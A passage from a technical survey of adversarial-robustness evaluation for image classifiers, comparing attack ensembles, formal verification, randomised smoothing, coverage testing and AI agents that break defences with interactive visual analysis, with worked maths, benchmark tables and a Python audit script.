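5. Use restoration to find the channels that carry the effect, so that there is a correct answer at that level too.

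The participants should be people who train image classifiers but did not help design the tool. The experimenters would randomly assign them to two groups and give everyone the same training time, attacked images and channel rankings. One group would use the visual tool, while the other would get the same measures in a programming notebook and could code any plot it wanted. Both groups should have the same AI coding assistant, since analysts would normally use one. Any difference in results would then come from the linked views rather than from better measures.

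Each participant would analyse a striped network and a control network in random order, without knowing which was which, and say whether each had an unusual weakness. If they reported one, they would name the affected class, describe the pattern and list the channels involved. Graders would score the answers without knowing which group they came from. The control networks are needed because a participant who always reported a weakness would find all the planted ones. The experimenters should also record how long each analysis takes and how confident participants are.

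A final measure would test whether the diagnosis is useful. Each participant would propose one change to the training images. The experimenters would make that change, retrain the network and attack it again. A participant who identified the stripes could propose filtering them out, while a vague answer such as "trucks are weak" would probably lead to a less effective change.

The study would need far more people than the existing ones. Suppose 40% of the notebook group identify the weakness. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about

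$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.6-0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

people in each group. If the tool doubled the success rate to 80%, about 20 per group would be enough. AI agents could take the same test in much larger numbers, with some using the visual interface and others only code. Their results would show whether the interface helps agents, but the human groups would still be necessary to show whether it helps people.

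## Automated robustness audits compared with visual analysis

An automated robustness audit tests a network under stated conditions and returns a result that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting a visualisation. The main kinds are attack ensembles, formal verification, randomised smoothing and coverage testing. More recently, researchers have measured how well AI agents can evaluate defences by themselves.

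Most audits try to pin down the same number. For a given norm and budget, an image is robust if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the label. Let $R^*$ be the share of test images that are robust. Nobody can find $R^*$ by trying every perturbation. Even at 1/255, where each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values can only go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, there are more than $10^{1465}$ possible versions of the image. Audits therefore approach $R^*$ from one side or the other:

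$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; R^* \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under an attack}.$$

An attack gives an upper bound on the number of robust images, because the images it fools are not robust and a better attack might fool more. A certificate is a proof that an image is robust. The number of certified images is a lower bound, because uncertified images may be robust too. A visual analysis may show that an attack works through two channels that detect wheels, but it gives neither bound because it doesn't search for stronger perturbations or rule any out.

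### Attack ensembles

The standard attack audit is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the user doesn't have to tune anything:

- Auto-PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps. It halves its step size when progress stalls and continues from the best point so far.
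- Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also aimed at nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It queries the network up to 5,000 times per image and needs no gradients.

The different loss in the second attack is there to get around gradient masking. In its untargeted form, it is

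$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10 for the true class, 4 and 2, the loss is −6/8, or −0.75. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the network look far more confident without changing any of its decisions, and the loss is still −0.75. However, this loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four. An analyst auditing a two-class network, such as the ballot readers that Mahmood and colleagues studied, has to use the plain difference between the logits.

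AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, since an attacker can use whichever works. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that had an accuracy of 79.28% without an attack and a robust accuracy of 52.4% as reported by its designers. Run separately, the four attacks left robust accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% (FAB) and 20.44% (Square Attack), an average of 43%. FAB didn't fool the network on a single image. The combined robust accuracy was 18.50%, lower than under Square Attack alone because the other attacks fooled the network on some images that Square Attack didn't.

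Any of AutoAttack's four attacks can fail badly when used alone. One network kept 89.48% of its predictions correct under Auto-PGD with the usual loss, but 0% with the new loss. Across 49 deterministic networks, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one, and the difference was over 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

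RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks mainly by their results under AutoAttack. It accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and don't run an optimisation loop on each image, because defences that break these rules often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the network much more robust.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry for $L_\infty$ attacks at 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The top CIFAR-100 entry was a WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Second place on both lists went to MeanSparse (June 2024), which adds a step to a trained network to suppress small variations in its activations.

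| Dataset and network | Accuracy, no attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse would lead both lists if AutoAttack were the only test. But RobustBench also records the best known result for each network, and on CIFAR-10 a version of Auto-PGD adapted to the added step lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy to 73.10%. AutoAttack had missed at least 218 vulnerable images out of 10,000. The leader's 73.71% is also only an upper bound, which a better attack could lower.

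The leading CIFAR-10 network classifies about 2,000 test images correctly until AutoAttack alters them. The leaderboard doesn't show which classes these images belong to or what they have in common.

### Formal verification

A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take an invented network with two inputs, both 0.5, and a budget of 0.1, so that each input can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. It has two hidden neurons, and $m$ is the lead of the correct class:

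$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.75 .$$

For the original input, $m$ is 1 − 0 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the prediction is correct. To find out whether $m$ can become negative, the verifier works forward:

1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and so is $h_1$.
2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is between −0.2 and 0.2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $h_2$ is between 0 and 0.2.
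3. The smallest $h_1$ and the largest $h_2$ give $m \ge 0.8 - 0.2 - 0.75 = -0.15$.

The bound is negative, so the proof fails even though the network is robust here. $h_1$ can equal 0.8 only when $x_1$ is 0.4, and $h_2$ can equal 0.2 only when $x_1$ is 0.6, so the two values cannot occur together. The interval method includes this impossible combination because it doesn't account for both neurons sharing the same inputs.

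Linear bound propagation, used in a method called CROWN, keeps that information by writing each bound as a formula in the inputs. Since $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive, $h_1$ equals it exactly. The other neuron can be on or off, so the verifier replaces its bent curve with a straight line that is never below it, $h_2 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$. Substituting both gives

$$m \ge 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.85 \ge -0.05 .$$

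This is closer, but still not enough. The last resort is branching, which splits the problem in two. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2$ is exactly $x_1 - x_2$, and $m = 2x_2 - 0.75$. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero, and $m = x_1 + x_2 - 0.75$. In both cases $m$ is at least 0.05, and therefore positive, so the image is certified.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these ideas and runs on graphics cards. The α stands for the adjustable slope of a line that stays below a ReLU. Many slopes are valid, and the verifier tunes them to get the tightest bound. The β stands for extra variables that feed the conditions of each split, such as $x_1 \ge x_2$, back into the bounds. Splitting takes the most computation, since 30 undecided neurons could produce a billion cases. To reduce this work, the verifier drops each case as soon as its bound turns positive.

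### How far verification reaches

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, so the maximum total is 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
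| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs PGD and then tries linear bounds without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Most counterexamples in this competition were thus easy to find, and the sophisticated methods mattered mainly for proving that other cases had none.

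The winner solved 94% of the problems, but this doesn't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of real images. The organisers' benchmarks include many small networks, and the two vision transformers among them have only two or three layers and an attack budget of 1/255.

Larger budgets and networks are harder. One of the benchmarks draws on six networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the results for three of them on CIFAR-10:

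| Network and budget | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

If the verifier settled every image that didn't time out, then $R^*$ at 2/255 is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the ordinary CNN-7 and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide version. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so it might be the more robust of the two. Running a strong attack on the images that timed out could narrow both ranges.

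The timeouts are also expensive. Across all six networks there were 2,994, which at 1,000 seconds each would take one machine about 35 days.

The 35.49% here and the 73.71% on RobustBench belong to different networks, so they are not two ends of one range. The certified network has much lower ordinary accuracy, a tradeoff made so that its robustness could be proved. Both bounds are available for a handwritten-digit network that Croce and Hein attacked with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Its designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack lowered the upper bound to 93.96%, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images in doubt.

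Proofs can also be wrong, because a verifier is a large program with bugs of its own. Rounding also makes a network's output on a real computer differ slightly from its exact mathematical value, which matters when a counterexample is very close to the decision boundary. A faulty proof is much harder to spot than a false counterexample, which is easy to check by running the network. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

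Verification can also confirm the lower limit on an image's smallest successful budget, which bisection with PGD leaves uncertain. If PGD finds an adversarial example for an image at 3/255 and a verifier proves the image safe at 2/255, the smallest successful budget is certain to be above 2/255 and no more than 3/255.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies networks that are too large for a verifier, but it does so by changing the classifier. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard guarantee in 2019. To classify an image, the method does the following:

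1. It makes many copies of the image and adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value.
2. It runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label.
3. It estimates the probability $p_A$ of that label and the probability $p_B$ of the runner-up, with allowance for sampling error.

The label is then guaranteed to stay the same for any perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

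$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

For a CIFAR-10 image, an $L_2$ radius of 0.64 also covers every $L_\infty$ change of up to 0.64/55.4, or roughly 2.9/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would take an $L_2$ radius of 1.74.

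The guarantee relies on a random sample, so it has a small chance of being wrong. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius, even if every copy gets the same label. With the chance of error set at one in a thousand and $\sigma = 0.5$, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 1.23, and 100,000 copies can certify at most about 1.91. A larger $\sigma$ allows a larger radius but also hides more of the image, so accuracy falls.

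The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, which may still be easy to fool. This matters if the analyst combines smoothing with a visual tool, because a ranking of the original network's channels explains the prediction for a single image, while the smoothed prediction comes from thousands of noisy images that may each activate different channels.

### Coverage testing

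Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in a tool called DeepXplore. They defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. DeepXplore changed inputs to make several networks trained for the same task give different outputs, and to activate neurons that no earlier test had activated. It found thousands of errors, including some in networks that steer cars.

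Suppose a layer has four channels, which respond to fur, wheels, wings and water. A cat picture activates the fur channel and a plane picture activates the wings and wheels channels, so together they cover 75% of the channels. Adding a ship picture brings coverage to 100%. But an attack that makes the network label the cat as a dog may use only channels that these pictures already activated. Coverage would be 100% whether such attacks fooled the network on all of the images or none of them.

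The plane image that Li and colleagues studied shows the same problem in a real network. The attack deactivated one wheel channel and activated another. Ordinary planes had already activated the first, and ordinary cars probably activate the second, so a coverage test would have found nothing new.

In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether coverage was a useful goal when generating tests. They found that raising coverage exposed fewer defects and produced less natural inputs and predictions biased towards certain classes. DeepXplore's success was therefore probably due more to comparing networks with one another than to coverage. Coverage can still show that a test set never activates part of a network, but it gives no bound on $R^*$.

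### AI agents that evaluate defences

A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness that an expert would find by adapting the attack to the defence, as happened with MeanSparse. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI agents could make such adaptations themselves. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and counts as breaking a defence if it reduces robust accuracy to less than half of the accuracy without an attack.

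Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published newer scores at the ICML 2025 machine-learning conference. The row for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the earlier version.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These models are well over a year old. Agents based on late-2026 models would probably do much better, but no newer scores seem to be public. The existing scores still show that success on tidy code was a poor guide to success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises but broke less than half as many research defences.

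An agent's failure is weak evidence that a defence works. In the earlier version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Partial successes can also fall short of the threshold, so a defence whose accuracy drops from 90% to 46% counts as unbroken. A success doesn't always discredit the original paper either, since Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with settings that weren't the best.

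A success is easy to verify, though. Anyone can run the network on the agent's images and check that the images are within the budget and get the wrong label, without trusting the agent's account. This makes agents easy to supervise for this job. In the earlier version, running the model cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If an agent instead looks at a set of charts and explains why a network confuses cats with dogs, checking its answer takes a separate experiment.

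### The approaches side by side

The entries for human time are rough estimates for someone who already knows the tools.

| Approach | Question answered | Images covered | Human time | Compute | Repeatability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ensemble | Which images can these attacks fool? | Whole test set | Under an hour | Up to about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image | High with fixed seeds | Missing vulnerable images |
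| Formal verification | Which images can no allowed change fool? | Whole test set if the network is small | Hours to days | Under a second to many minutes per image | High, except near the time limit | Leaving robust images unproved |
| Randomised smoothing | What size of change can't alter the majority vote? | Often a sample | Hours, plus retraining with noise | Up to 100,000 runs per image | High with enough copies | Certifying too small a radius |
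| Coverage testing | Which neurons have the tests activated? | Whole test set | Under an hour | One run per image | High | Mistaking coverage for safety |
| AI agent | Can the agent find an attack that works? | 1,000 in AutoAdvExBench | Little, plus checking | A few dollars, plus running the network | Varies between runs | Mistaking broken code for robustness |
| Visual analysis | How might the attack have caused these errors? | A few images up close, thousands in overview | Hours per question | Seconds to hours | Depends on the analyst | Accepting a plausible but false cause |

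The methods in the table serve different purposes. Only the one in the last row addresses causes, and it is also the only one that usually produces an explanation it can't check. It also takes the most human time per image, which is a reason to use audit results to choose where to apply it.

### What a script can do without a display

Code can compute the measures in visual tools, such as robust accuracy for each class, without the interactive views. The short program below uses the Python packages from AutoAttack and RobustBench to load a published CIFAR-10 network, attack 1,000 test images, print the robust accuracy for each class, and list the ten final-layer channels that contributed most when the network misclassified attacked cat images as dogs.

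```python
import torch
from autoattack import AutoAttack
from robustbench.utils import load_model
from robustbench.data import load_cifar10

x, y = load_cifar10(n_examples=1000)
net = load_model('Carmon2019Unlabeled', dataset='cifar10',
                 threat_model='Linf').cuda().eval()

seen = {}     # stores the pooled activations entering the last layer
net.fc.register_forward_hook(
    lambda layer, inputs, out: seen.update(a=inputs[0].detach()))

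def run(images):
    labels, acts = [], []
    with torch.no_grad():
        for batch in images.split(100):
            labels.append(net(batch.cuda()).argmax(1).cpu())
            acts.append(seen['a'].cpu())
    return torch.cat(labels), torch.cat(acts)

attack = AutoAttack(net, norm='Linf', eps=8/255)
x_adv = attack.run_standard_evaluation(x, y, bs=100)
before, a = run(x)
after, a_adv = run(x_adv)

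for c in range(10):                       # robust accuracy by class
    print(c, (after[y == c] == c).float().mean().item())

CAT, DOG = 3, 5
pick = (before == CAT) & (y == CAT) & (after == DOG)
w = net.fc.weight.detach().cpu()
C = (w[DOG] - w[CAT]) * (a_adv - a)[pick].mean(0)
print(C.topk(10))                         # ranked channels
```

The second-to-last line computes the exact terms $C_k$ from the discussion of neuron rankings, averaged over the chosen cats. It works because this network has a single linear layer after pooling.

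With 1,000 images there are about 100 per class, so the class figures have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points. The ranking is meaningless if no cat image was misclassified as a dog. AutoAttack returns the first successful image for each original, so the selected cat images may come from different attacks, which change the activations by different amounts. Rerunning one attack on the same images gives a cleaner ranking.

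A few more lines of code would produce the matrix of true and predicted classes, sort the images by their smallest successful budget, or compare the top ten channels with random sets of ten. The script can repeat all of this after every training run. A colleague who runs it with the same seeds should get nearly the same numbers, whereas clicking through linked views rarely leaves such a clear record.

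### What the display may add

A script measures only what its programmer thought to measure. The program above would report a low robust accuracy for cats, but not that some of the cat pictures are so poor that a person would struggle to recognise the animal. The expert who used ATVis noticed this by looking at the images.

Visualizations also help analysts form hypotheses about causes. Li and colleagues noticed that a channel's mask had moved from a cat's face to its feet. A program could easily have measured that movement, but only after someone suspected that location mattered. Once an analyst has seen such a pattern, it makes sense to measure it in every image, because a pattern in three chosen pictures may be rare in the rest.

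An analyst who browses visualizations until something stands out will find something, even in a network with no special weakness. A network with 512 final channels and ten classes has 46,080 combinations of a channel and an ordered pair of classes. If each had a 1% chance of looking unusual by accident, about 460 would. Analysts can guard against this by testing a suspected weakness on images they didn't use to find it.

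A notebook with a few static plots might work just as well as interactive views, since no published user study has compared the two for finding adversarial weaknesses. The best argument for interactive views is that they let an analyst look quickly through many groups of images, which matters most when the analyst doesn't yet know what to look for.

### Using both

Audits and visual analysis fit together in five steps:

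1. **Audit.** Run AutoAttack at two or three budgets, along with an attack adapted to any defence, and check for gradient masking. If the network is small enough, run a verifier on the images that survive.
2. **Locate.** Use a script to find the classes with unusually low robust accuracy, the wrong labels they turn into, and the images with the smallest successful budgets. Set half of the images aside.
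3. **Explain.** Look at the other half, including some that resisted the attack. Rank the channels, work out what the top ones respond to, and write down a possible cause together with a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.
4. **Intervene.** On the images set aside, restore the suspected channels' clean activations and compare the result with random channels. If the cause holds up, change the training images, the labels or the network accordingly.
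5. **Audit again.** Attack the changed network from scratch with the same budgets and at least as many steps, and report every class.

The last step needs the full audit because a repair can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose an analyst finds that a network relies too much on fur texture to recognise cats, and retrains it with altered pictures. In this invented example, each class has 1,000 test images:

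| Robust accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 24% | 30% |
| Dogs | 45% | 38% |
| Average of the other eight classes | 55% | 55% |

The network now gets 60 more cats right but 70 more dogs wrong, so it may simply have become more likely to label a picture "cat". An analyst who retested only cats would report a success, because the gain for cats is larger than its margin of error of about four percentage points. Retraining with several random seeds, with and without the altered pictures, would show how much of either change is due to chance.

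If no class, label or group of images stands out in the second step, there may be no specific weak point to explain, and the procedure can stop there. If restoring the suspected channels does no better than restoring random ones, the explanation is probably wrong, and the analyst should return to the third step before retraining the network.

### When to skip the visual steps

Visual analysis isn't worth the time when its findings wouldn't affect what happens next. Someone choosing between two finished networks, or checking whether a network meets a required robust accuracy, needs only the audit. The audit is also enough for routine tests after each training run, unless the per-class results change unexpectedly.

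PGD at 8/255 will probably reduce an undefended network's robust accuracy to nearly zero for every class. The obvious remedy is adversarial training or a robust network from RobustBench, regardless of which channels the attack used. Looking for specific causes makes more sense afterwards, when the remaining errors are concentrated in a few classes.

If a verifier has certified every image that matters at the required perturbation budget, there are no successful attacks on those images to explain within that budget. A detailed explanation also won't improve safety if the analyst can't change the network, its training data or how people use it.

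The visual steps are most worthwhile when the audit finds a large, stable weakness that nobody can explain, and someone can fix it. A robust accuracy of 24% for cats in a network that averages about 51% is a good example, because the remedy depends on whether the cause is poor photographs, unsuitable labels or a feature that the network shouldn't rely on.
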